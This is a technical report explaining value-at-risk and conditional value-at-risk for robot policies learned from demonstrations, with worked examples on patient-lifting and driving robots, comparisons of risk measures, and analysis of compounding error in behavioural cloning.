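# Value-at-risk of a robot policy learned from demonstrations

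## Learning from demonstrations and the definition of value-at-risk

To teach a robot a task from demonstrations, engineers record a person or an existing controller performing it many times, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. Robots trained this way often do about as well as their teacher on average, but a good average can hide a small share of runs that go very badly. Value-at-risk (VaR), a measure from finance, shows where those bad runs begin. It is the cost that a run will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

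*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Suppose a nurse gave the demonstrations. She is called the demonstrator or, in many papers, the expert. At each moment the robot observes a state (the angles of its joints, the patient's position, the load on its arms) and takes an action. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. It may involve chance, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One complete run of the policy, here one lift from first grip until the patient is safely seated, is called a rollout, and the record of its states and actions is called a trajectory.

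A cost function $c(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action, and higher is worse. A jolt to the patient's spine costs a lot, a second's delay very little. Adding up the costs along one rollout gives the trajectory cost:

$$C = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, gives later costs less weight. Many papers use rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and the total reward of a rollout is its return.

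The cost function that matters is the nurse's own, and nobody has written it down. Simulated benchmarks come with a cost function, which researchers usually use to train an artificial demonstrator and can then use to score every run of the imitator exactly. A hospital cannot score its robot this way, so it faces two risks: bad luck during a lift and a mistake about what the nurse was trying to achieve.

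### From demonstrations to a policy

Behavioural cloning copies the nurse's actions. From pairs of a state and the action she took in it, the algorithm fits a function that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. In a typical implementation, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a neural network on 70% of their state-action pairs and stopped when its error on the other 30% no longer fell. The robot need not move during training. But the method does not model why the nurse acted as she did, and if the patient slumps in a way that the demonstrations don't include, the policy can only extrapolate. Ho and Ermon add that cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data, since small errors compound over a run.

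Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the actions as evidence of a goal. It looks for a cost function that would explain the nurse's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, then finds a policy that does well by that function. The version on which Ho and Ermon build solves

$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

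where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]$ is the mean trajectory cost under $\pi$, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The inner step finds the cheapest policy under a candidate cost function, with a bonus for randomness. The outer step picks the cost function that makes even this cheapest rival look expensive beside the nurse.

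Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that IRL is attractive because a goal carries over to situations the nurse never demonstrated. But demonstrations do not uniquely determine the goal. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, as Brown and Niekum note, and a reward of zero everywhere is trivially consistent with any behaviour. If the nurse always pauses halfway through a lift, she may be letting the patient's blood pressure settle or she may be shifting her own grip. A robot with stronger arms should copy the pause only in the first case.

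Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method that Ho and Ermon proposed, goes straight to a policy and treats the nurse's average pattern of behaviour as her intent. The pattern has a precise form, the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, P_{\pi}(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

where $P_{\pi}$ is the probability of an event when $\pi$ controls the robot.

The occupancy measure $\rho_{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often, on average, a policy $\pi$ visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The mean trajectory cost is the sum of each pair's cost weighted by its occupancy, $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\rho_{\pi}(s,a)$. A robot whose occupancy measure equals the nurse's therefore has the same mean cost as she does under every cost function, including the one she never wrote down.

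Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the cost function, recovers exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. With real data an exact match is a bad idea. The recordings are finite, so most pairs of state and action never occur in them, and the robot would have to avoid everything that the nurse merely happened not to do. GAIL settles for an approximate match, which it reaches by repeating a short loop:

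1. The current policy runs, usually in simulation, and produces state-action pairs of its own.
2. A classifier $D$ trains to tell these pairs from the nurse's, with outputs near 1 for the robot's pairs and near 0 for hers.
3. The policy takes a small step to lower its cost, where the cost of a pair is $\log D(s,a)$. This pushes it towards pairs that the classifier takes for the nurse's.

When the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, the occupancy measures agree. The loop minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL in this form. The loop needs about as many trial runs as reinforcement learning with the true cost function would, which rules out training on patients.

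Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that the demonstrator gets 1 and a policy of random actions gets 0. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, however. These scores measure typical performance. A small mismatch in the occupancy measure can produce the same mean cost whether it is spread over all runs or all concentrated in a few disastrous ones. In *RAIL*, a paper on risk-averse imitation learning, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that GAIL policies often had heavier tails of very costly runs than their demonstrators.

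### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let $X$ be the trajectory cost of a single rollout. It is a random quantity, because patients and starting positions vary and the policy's own actions may too. Choose a confidence level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \min\{z : P(X \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

If the 0.95-VaR of the lifting policy is 12, at least 95% of lifts have a cost of 12 or less, and 12 is the smallest number for which this is true. A hospital that requires a 0.95-VaR of at most 12 therefore requires that no more than 5% of lifts have a cost above 12. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explicitly equate a limit on VaR with a limit on the probability of a large loss in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*.

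VaR carries no information about how bad the remaining 5% are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over that worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. When costs vary continuously, it is the mean of all costs at or above the VaR, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \ge \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)]$. When many runs share exactly the same cost, the cut at $\alpha$ can fall in the middle of a lump, and the definition has to split the lump. Sarykalin and colleagues give the general form:

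$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid X > \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)], \qquad \lambda = \frac{P(X \le \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)) - \alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the fraction of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes whose cost exactly equals the VaR. If the VaR is the highest possible cost, the CVaR equals the VaR. The weight matters in practice because any finite set of test runs gives a distribution in which each observed cost has positive probability.

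Both measures come from finance, where $X$ is the loss on a portfolio. Banking regulations such as Basel I and II use a form of VaR for daily losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) wrote *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* for investment companies and brokerage firms. They give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual confidence levels and note that their method would also work for percentiles outside finance. Roboticists also use VaR. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) lists it among the popular risk metrics in the robotics literature, though the paper argues for others.

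The main result of Rockafellar and Uryasev is a way to get CVaR without finding the VaR first:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\nu)^{+}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(X-\nu)^{+}$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $\nu$, or zero if it does not. Raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term and takes about $\delta P(X>\nu)/(1-\alpha)$ off the second. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a $1-\alpha$ share of runs lies above the threshold, and it stops falling when $\nu$ reaches the VaR. Minimising the sum gives both the CVaR, which is the minimum, and the VaR, which is the smallest threshold that attains it.

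The 1999 proof assumes continuous losses, and the later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers discrete ones. The formula matters for robots because the expression is convex in $\nu$, and therefore easy to minimise, and because a training algorithm can adjust the policy and the threshold together.

### Two policies compared

Suppose the hospital has two candidate policies. Policy A has a cost of 10 in every run. Policy B has a cost of 9 in 96% of runs and 30 in the other 4%, such as when the patient slips and the robot has to catch him.

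| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 9.84 |
| 0.90-VaR | 10 | 9 |
| 0.95-VaR | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99-VaR | 10 | 30 |
| 0.90-CVaR | 10 | 17.4 |
| 0.95-CVaR | 10 | 25.8 |
| 0.99-CVaR | 10 | 30 |

B has the lower mean cost, $0.96 \times 9 + 0.04 \times 30 = 9.84$, and the lower 0.95-VaR, since 96% of its runs have a cost of at most 9. A hospital that looked only at these two figures would choose B, the policy that drops its patients. But B has the higher 0.95-CVaR. The worst 5% of its runs consist of the 4% with a cost of 30 and another 1% with a cost of 9, so their average cost is $(0.04 \times 30 + 0.01 \times 9)/0.05 = 25.8$.

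The minimisation formula gives the same answer. The expression is $9 + 20 \times 0.04 \times 21 = 25.8$ at $\nu = 9$, compared with 44.8 at $\nu = 8$ and 26 at $\nu = 10$.

B's VaR stays at 9 up to the level $\alpha = 0.96$ and jumps to 30 immediately above it, so a hospital that computes VaR at 0.95 and one that computes it at 0.97 will reach opposite conclusions about the same robot. CVaR rises smoothly to 30.

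Santara and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR and equate this with the minimisation formula. The two agree for continuous costs, but not for policy B. Every run of B costs at least 9, which is its 0.95-VaR, so the mean is taken over the whole distribution. That mean is 9.84, which makes B look better than A, whose CVaR is 10.

The other shortcut assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. VaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.64 at the 0.95 level and 2.33 at 0.99. B's standard deviation is about 4.1, so this method gives a 0.95-VaR of about 16.6 and a 0.99-VaR of about 19.4, while the true values are 9 and 30. VaR is defined for any distribution. Santara and colleagues write that VaR, unlike CVaR, cannot be applied when the distribution is not normal, but that is true only of this shortcut.

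### Sign and α in the literature

In this report, $X$ is a cost, so higher values are worse, and $\alpha$ is the confidence level. Papers differ on both conventions, so a reader comparing numbers across papers can easily interpret them backwards.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik work with returns, where lower is worse. They therefore seek to maximize VaR and CVaR, and their CVaR lies below their VaR, whereas a cost-based CVaR lies above it. Reversing the sign converts costs to returns, so in their terms policy B has a 0.95-VaR of −9 and a 0.95-CVaR of −25.8.

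The letters are easier to confuse. Rockafellar and Uryasev write $\beta$ for the confidence level and $\alpha$ for the VaR itself. Other writers use $\alpha$ for the tail share, so their 0.05-VaR is the 0.95-VaR here. Both usages can appear in one paper. Sarykalin and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the confidence level, but their integral for CVaR, which they credit to Acerbi, averages the VaR over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$. Under their own definition, this is an average over the lowest-cost runs, which comes to 9 for policy B at 0.95. The integral that fits their definition averages over the levels from $\alpha$ to 1 and gives 25.8.

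A reader can tell which meaning of $\alpha$ a paper uses by letting $\alpha$ go to zero in its formula for CVaR. If CVaR becomes the mean, as Santara and colleagues note of their formula, $\alpha$ is the confidence level; if it becomes the worst possible outcome, $\alpha$ is the tail share.

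## Choosing the loss, the source of risk and the risk measure

Whether a VaR is too high depends on who bears the cost of the bad runs. A hotel with a fleet of vacuum robots may run them 100,000 times a year. If a robot gets stuck under a bed in 4% of runs, the hotel budgets for 4,000 rescues. The cost of these rescues is spread over all the runs, so the mean cost per run is nearly all the manager needs to know.

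A patient has no such budget. The robot may lift him five times in his life, and if it breaks his hip on the second lift, a thousand gentle lifts of other patients don't help him. If the 0.95-VaR of the lifting policy equals the loss assigned to a broken hip, at least one lift in twenty is that bad or worse. Surgery and driving are similar, since the harm is often permanent and those who suffer it cannot average it out over later runs. Santara and colleagues name both as applications where the heavy tails of GAIL policies make their reliability questionable. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in an autonomous car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash.

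Where a single failure is unacceptable, repetition increases the risk. Policy B from the previous section drops its patient in 4% of lifts, so it has only a 13% chance of completing 50 lifts without a drop.

Brown and colleagues make the same distinction between a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road and a vacuum robot that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. The vacuum robot can be much less cautious, because the worst it is likely to do is clean badly.

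A high VaR does not show that the robot learned badly. Lifting a frail patient who may faint is risky whoever does it. If the robot's 0.95-VaR is 12 and the nurse's is 11 on the same kind of patient, most of the risk belongs to the task. Santara and colleagues therefore ran both the demonstrator and the GAIL policy 250 times on two simulated tasks, a hopping robot and a humanoid, and compared the two tails. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turn the comparison into a requirement. They look for the policy with the lowest mean cost whose CVaR is no worse than the demonstrator's:

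$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[C^{\pi}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C^{\pi}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C^{\pi_E})$$

Here $C^{\pi}$ is the trajectory cost of the policy and $C^{\pi_E}$ that of the demonstrator. Because the demonstrator's cost function is unknown, Lacotte and colleagues train the robot using the cost function under which it compares worst with the demonstrator. Matching the demonstrator's risk is a weak standard if the demonstrator is careless. Brown and colleagues instead aim for policies that may be safer than the demonstrations.

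The VaR is also meaningful only if the cost scale is, because doubling every cost doubles the VaR without changing anything about the robot. Majumdar and Pavone require costs to be expressed in money, which at least gives the VaR a unit. A cost function inferred from demonstrations has no unit. If a reward function explains the nurse's behaviour, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand, so rescaling can turn a policy's nonzero shortfall into any positive number. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$, and requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. This makes policies comparable within one model, but a hospital still has to find out what kind of behaviour a shortfall of, say, 0.5 corresponds to before it can call the figure high or low.

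### Bad luck and a misread goal

The designer has to choose which random quantity to measure. One candidate is the trajectory cost under an agreed cost function. This cost varies by chance from run to run, and the resulting risk is called aleatoric.

The other candidate is the policy loss, which Brown and Niekum call the expected value difference:

$$L(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}$$

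where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. It is the amount by which the policy falls short, on average, of the best policy for that goal. Nobody knows $R$, but the demonstrations $D$ make some candidates more probable than others, and this posterior over reward functions, $P(R|D)$, turns the policy loss into a random quantity too. Its tail is epistemic risk, the risk from not knowing which goal the demonstrator had. A 0.95-VaR of 2 for the policy loss means that, given the demonstrations, there is at least a 95% probability that the policy's average shortfall is 2 or less.

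Neither quantity can replace the other, because they leave out different sources of risk. The policy loss is a difference between two expected returns, so it averages out the variation between individual runs. A trajectory cost under one assumed cost function leaves out uncertainty about that function.

A driving example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ. A car learns from a driver who moved out of the right-hand lane before both junctions in her recordings. She probably did so by chance and cared only about avoiding emergency braking, which has a loss of 10. But there is a 10% probability that she was making room for merging traffic, in which case blocking the merging lane has a loss of 8 per trip. Engineers can choose between two policies, "Keep right" and "Move over". "Keep right" never needs emergency braking but always blocks the merging lane. "Move over" never blocks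 it but needs emergency braking on 6% of trips.

| | Keep right | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR of trajectory cost, if only braking matters | 0 | 10 |
| Policy loss if only braking matters (probability 0.9) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Policy loss if blocking matters too (probability 0.1) | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.95-VaR of policy loss | 7.4 | 0.6 |

If blocking matters, keeping right has a cost of 8 per trip and moving over has an average cost of 0.6, so keeping right is worse by 7.4. An engineer who assumes the most probable goal is the true one and measures trajectory cost would choose "keep right". One who measures policy loss would choose "move over", but that figure would not show that moving over throws passengers against their seat belts on one trip in seventeen.

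One can merge the two risks by drawing a goal from the posterior, then a run, and recording the cost. The 0.95-VaR is then 8 for "keep right" and 10 for "move over". These figures are correct, but they don't show whether more demonstrations would reduce the risk. A few more recordings at junctions would settle whether the driver meant to make room, and could reduce the 8 to 0, but they would not make the other car brake less. Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot whose policy loss is too high should ask for more demonstrations until the loss is within an acceptable margin. This works only for epistemic risk.

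The two risks also differ in that bad luck affects only some runs, while a misread goal is the same in every run. A robot that has misunderstood why the nurse pauses during a lift will make the same mistake with every patient.

Measuring epistemic risk also requires choosing what to compare the policy with. Brown and Niekum compare it with the best possible policy. Brown and colleagues consider both the policy's own return, with no comparison, and the margin between its return and the demonstrator's. In one of their experiments, the only demonstration on a grid stayed on white cells, so it was unclear how bad the red cells were. The policy with the best 0.95-CVaR for its own return took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry penalties and the longer route crosses more of them. The policy with the best 0.95-CVaR for the margin avoided red cells completely, because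 if they carried a large penalty, a robot that crossed one would incur it and the demonstrator would not. A hospital that wants to replace a procedure it already trusts has good reason to use the margin.

### Conditions for a sensible risk measure

After choosing the random quantity, we need a risk measure that reduces its distribution to one number. The mean, VaR, CVaR and the worst case all do this. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for such a measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* and called measures that meet them "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone interpret the conditions for robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit an amount $\rho(X)$ large enough to convince the agency that he can cover the random cost $X$. The conditions then describe how a reasonable agency would set the deposit.

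| Condition | Formula | Meaning for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain needs no larger deposit. |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ | A fixed charge of $c$ raises the deposit by exactly $c$. |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta X) = \beta\rho(X)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100. |
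| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | Two robots together need no larger deposit than the two separately. |

Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. Comonotone additivity says that if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits, because neither robot can make up for the other's failure. Law invariance means that two tasks with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit, whatever events produce those costs. The mean, CVaR and the worst case meet all six conditions. VaR meets all of them except subadditivity.

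Violations can lead to odd decisions. Many roboticists measure risk as the mean plus a multiple of the variance, but Majumdar and Pavone show that this breaks monotonicity. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.4375 for the second. A robot that minimises this sum will therefore choose the second, because its costs are less spread out.

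VaR's violation of the condition is easiest to see with rare accidents. Suppose a robot performs two independent subtasks, each with a 4% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 100. Each subtask has a 0.95-VaR of 0, because 96% of attempts cause no loss. The chance that both succeed is $0.96^2 = 0.9216$, which leaves a 7.84% chance of at least one failure. Because this exceeds 5%, the 0.95-VaR of the pair is 100, although the VaRs of the separate subtasks add up to 0. CVaR satisfies the condition here, since it is 80 for each subtask and 103.2 for the pair, less than the sum of 160.

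This matters for anyone who certifies a robot in parts. Suppose a lift has ten independent stages, each of which fails 4% of the time. Every stage passes inspection with a 0.95-VaR of 0, but the complete lift fails about one time in three.

VaR's violation of subadditivity may not be a serious objection to using it. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a finance paper, concludes from theory and simulations that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. This is less reassuring for robots, because portfolio losses usually vary smoothly, while a robot's costs often fall into two clusters, uneventful runs and accidents. Such clustering produced the jump from 0 to 100. Majumdar and Pavone question whether subadditivity is the right condition for low-level control at all. A humanoid's cost may combine a penalty for leaning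 with a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one without the other, so it is not clear what their separate risks would mean.

### Mean, VaR, CVaR and worst case

The mean is a good choice when the losses have no long tail, as Majumdar and Pavone accept, or when one owner bears all the losses and can absorb them. Most vacuum robots meet both conditions.

VaR is easy to explain to people who know no statistics. In the lecture slides *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum states the bound in one sentence: with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of outcomes will be worse than X. The user then checks whether X is acceptable. Brown and Niekum chose VaR because it is widely used and easy to compute from samples, and they note that their method could use other measures. Which outcome marks the VaR depends only on how the outcomes are ranked.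 If designers disagree about whether dropping a patient is a loss of 30 or 3,000, but agree that it is worse than anything else, they will agree on which run marks the VaR. A finite set of test runs can also bound VaR without any assumption about the largest possible loss, but it cannot bound CVaR without one.

The drawback of VaR is that it ignores the size of losses in the tail, as policy B showed. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme case. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and $10^{10}$ with the same probabilities. The 0.7-VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it will choose the second, accepting a 20% chance of a cost of $10^{10}$ to lower the VaR by 0.01. At the usual levels of 0.9 and above, VaR would reflect this loss, but it could still miss one as rare as policy B's drops.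 This weakness matters little when all failures are equally bad. If the only question is whether the car hits an obstacle, a limit on the probability of a collision is enough.

CVaR measures how bad the tail is, and in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. CVaR also has an interpretation that suits robots well. Lacotte and colleagues write it as the highest mean cost that reweighting the runs can produce if no run's weight grows by more than a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 20 at the 0.95 level. Accidents that happen in 4% of policy B's test runs can then make up 80% of all runs, which raises the mean cost to $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 9 = 25.8$, policy B's 0.95-CVaR. A robot with an acceptable 0.95-CVaR therefore has an acceptable mean cost even if accidents are up to 20 times as common on the ward as in the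 laboratory. However, the reweighting covers only accidents that occurred in the tests, and the result depends on the costs that designers find hardest to set.

A limit on CVaR can also lead to conflicting decisions, depending on when it is applied. Suppose half of all patients are heavy, and every lift of a heavy patient incurs a loss of 3. A lift of a light patient incurs a loss of 6 with probability one third and otherwise none. At a confidence level of one third, the CVaR is 3 for each group, but 3.75 for a patient whose weight is still unknown. A hospital with a limit of 3 would reject the robot before learning a patient's weight, but accept it afterward, whether the patient was heavy or light. This cannot happen with a limit on VaR, because if at most 5% of lifts exceed the limit in each group, at most 5% do so overall. For a robot that makes decisions in sequence, Majumdar and Pavone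 recommend applying the measure one step at a time, from the last step back to the first. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Using the worst case as the risk measure requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them. Majumdar and Pavone consider it defensible for low-level tasks such as following a planned path. For other tasks, it can make the robot too cautious to do its job. They write that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Brown and colleagues mention a car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

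Assuming the worst about the demonstrator's goal can favour the more dangerous robot. Brown and Niekum showed this on a simulated three-lane highway. Their single demonstration lasted 100 steps, and the driver changed lanes at random without hitting anyone. They computed two upper bounds on the policy loss of three cars, one under the worst possible reward function and one for the 0.95-VaR over probable reward functions.

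| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe car last. The bound depends on the largest difference between the demonstration and the policy in how often a feature appears. The safe car differs most from the demonstrator in its use of lanes, and the worst possible reward function depends only on that. The VaR bound uses the demonstrator's actions as evidence that such a function is improbable, and ranks the cars correctly. However, the experiment had only three cars with very different habits, and even so the VaR bounds of the first two are close.

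### Choosing the confidence level

Brown and Niekum write that $\alpha$ should depend on the possibility of catastrophic failure and the user's risk aversion. The usual values of $\alpha$ come from finance. A bank that computes a 0.99-VaR for daily losses expects to lose more than that amount on two or three trading days a year. But a robot may do as many runs in a week as the bank has trading days in a year.

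For aleatoric risk, the level $\alpha$ can be chosen from the number of runs. If the $\alpha$-VaR is within the limit, a hospital that performs $N$ lifts a year should expect at most $N(1-\alpha)$ of them to exceed the limit. With 2,000 lifts, that is 100 at the 0.95 level, 20 at 0.99 and 2 at 0.999. A hundred uncomfortable jolts a year may be tolerable, but a hundred falls are not, so falls need a higher level.

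Where even one event would be too many, the hospital can start from the probability $p$ that it will accept of seeing any at all. If the runs are independent, it needs

$$\alpha \ge (1-p)^{1/N} \approx 1 - \frac{p}{N}$$

To keep the chance of at least one fall in 2,000 lifts to 10%, $\alpha$ must be about 0.99995, and confirming that level takes tens of thousands of test runs. Setting several limits makes sense, for example one for jolts at 0.95 and one for falls at 0.99995. This also guards against missing the sudden jump in policy B's VaR just above 0.96, which can happen with a single level.

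The calculation does not apply to epistemic risk. Even if the 0.95-VaR of the policy loss is within the limit, there may still be a 5% probability that the robot has badly misread the goal, and the same mistake would then affect all 2,000 lifts. More lifts would not change this probability, but they would increase the harm if the robot has misread the goal. The VaR level should therefore rise with the severity of the mistake and with the number of lifts the robot will perform before anyone notices it.

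When engineers use $\alpha$ to train the robot as well as to judge it, a higher $\alpha$ can make the robot perform worse on some terrain. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot by trial and error in simulation, with CVaR constraints at several levels, and tested it on real ground. On turf with soft cones hidden underneath, the policy trained at the 0.95 level succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 60% at the 0.75 level and 55% for a policy trained only on the mean. On a ramp, the 0.75 policy succeeded in 70% of runs, the 0.95 policy in 55% and the policy trained on the mean in 30%. The 0.95 policy failed to climb the ramp in 30% of runs because its steps were too short. With 15 runs per setting, some of these gaps amount to only a few runs, but the results don't support the idea that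 one level is best everywhere.

Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies as it walked, based on the reward it collected. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled within about two minutes on the policy with the highest reward. On the turf, it soon stopped using the 0.95 policy, under which it was least likely to fall, because the other two earned more reward on average.

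## How a learned policy departs from the demonstrator in rare cases

A robot that learned to lift patients from recordings of a nurse can drop a patient because its own small errors led it into a position the nurse never reached, or because the patient did something he never did in the recordings. It may also have learned the wrong goal, or averaged two grips that each work on their own. These causes show up differently in testing and need different fixes.

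### Small errors that grow

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the states that the nurse visited, but on the ward the robot's own actions determine which states it visits. If it grips the patient two centimetres too low, it has no demonstration to follow, because the nurse always gripped at the right height. Its next action is a guess, which tilts the patient slightly and leads to an even less familiar state. A replay of such a run looks normal at first, then drifts further from the recordings at each step.

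The name for this is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it can make the extra cost of a cloned policy grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a task of $T$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and let $J(\pi)$ be the mean trajectory cost without discounting. Then

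$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from two factors of $T$. Until its first mistake, the robot is in states that the demonstrator also visits, so the probability of any mistake during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the robot may never return to those states, and the total cost of the run can then be as high as $T$.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a cloned policy has a mean cost of $(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$. The mean would have this value if a share $\varepsilon T$ of the runs cost $T$ each and the rest cost the same as the demonstrator's. So although the bound concerns the mean, a small share of runs that cost $T$ can account for all of the extra cost.

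Suppose a lift has 100 steps, the demonstrator's cost is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0004. Then 4% of runs cost 100, which gives a mean of 4, a 0.95-VaR of 0 and a 0.95-CVaR of 80. In a task twice as long, 8% of runs cost 200, so the mean rises to 16 and the 0.95-VaR rises from 0 to 200. An engineer who checks the policy against the recordings action by action would find 99.96% agreement in both tasks.

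Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra mean loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the robot itself reaches. The value of $u$ is small for a robot that wipes a table, because a missed spot can wait for the next stroke, and large for a robot that holds a patient over the edge of a bed. Measuring and reducing the error rate in the robot's own states requires someone to say what the demonstrator would have done there, which is how Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm collects its training data.

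The quadratic bound became a standard reason to prefer methods that consult the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid quadratic growth without such help if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it assigns a lower probability to the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the policy applies one rule at every step, the extra mean cost is at most about $T\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies.

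A simple case shows why the second factor of $T$ disappears. A candidate policy that departs from the nurse at some point in 1% of lifts has a $0.99^{1000}$ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of agreeing with her throughout 1,000 recorded lifts. Training will almost certainly reject it, whether a lift has 100 steps or 10,000. A longer task then increases the loss from each failed run but no longer makes failed runs more common. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run when measured on a scale independent of that length.

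The guarantee requires the demonstrator's exact policy to be among the candidates. It also weakens when demonstrators vary their actions, as people do. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is then unavoidable in general if costs can arise at every step. Rejecting candidates that disagree with the demonstrator works only if the right candidate can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. This is reasonable for moves in a game but not for joint speeds, which a robot arm never reproduces to the last decimal.

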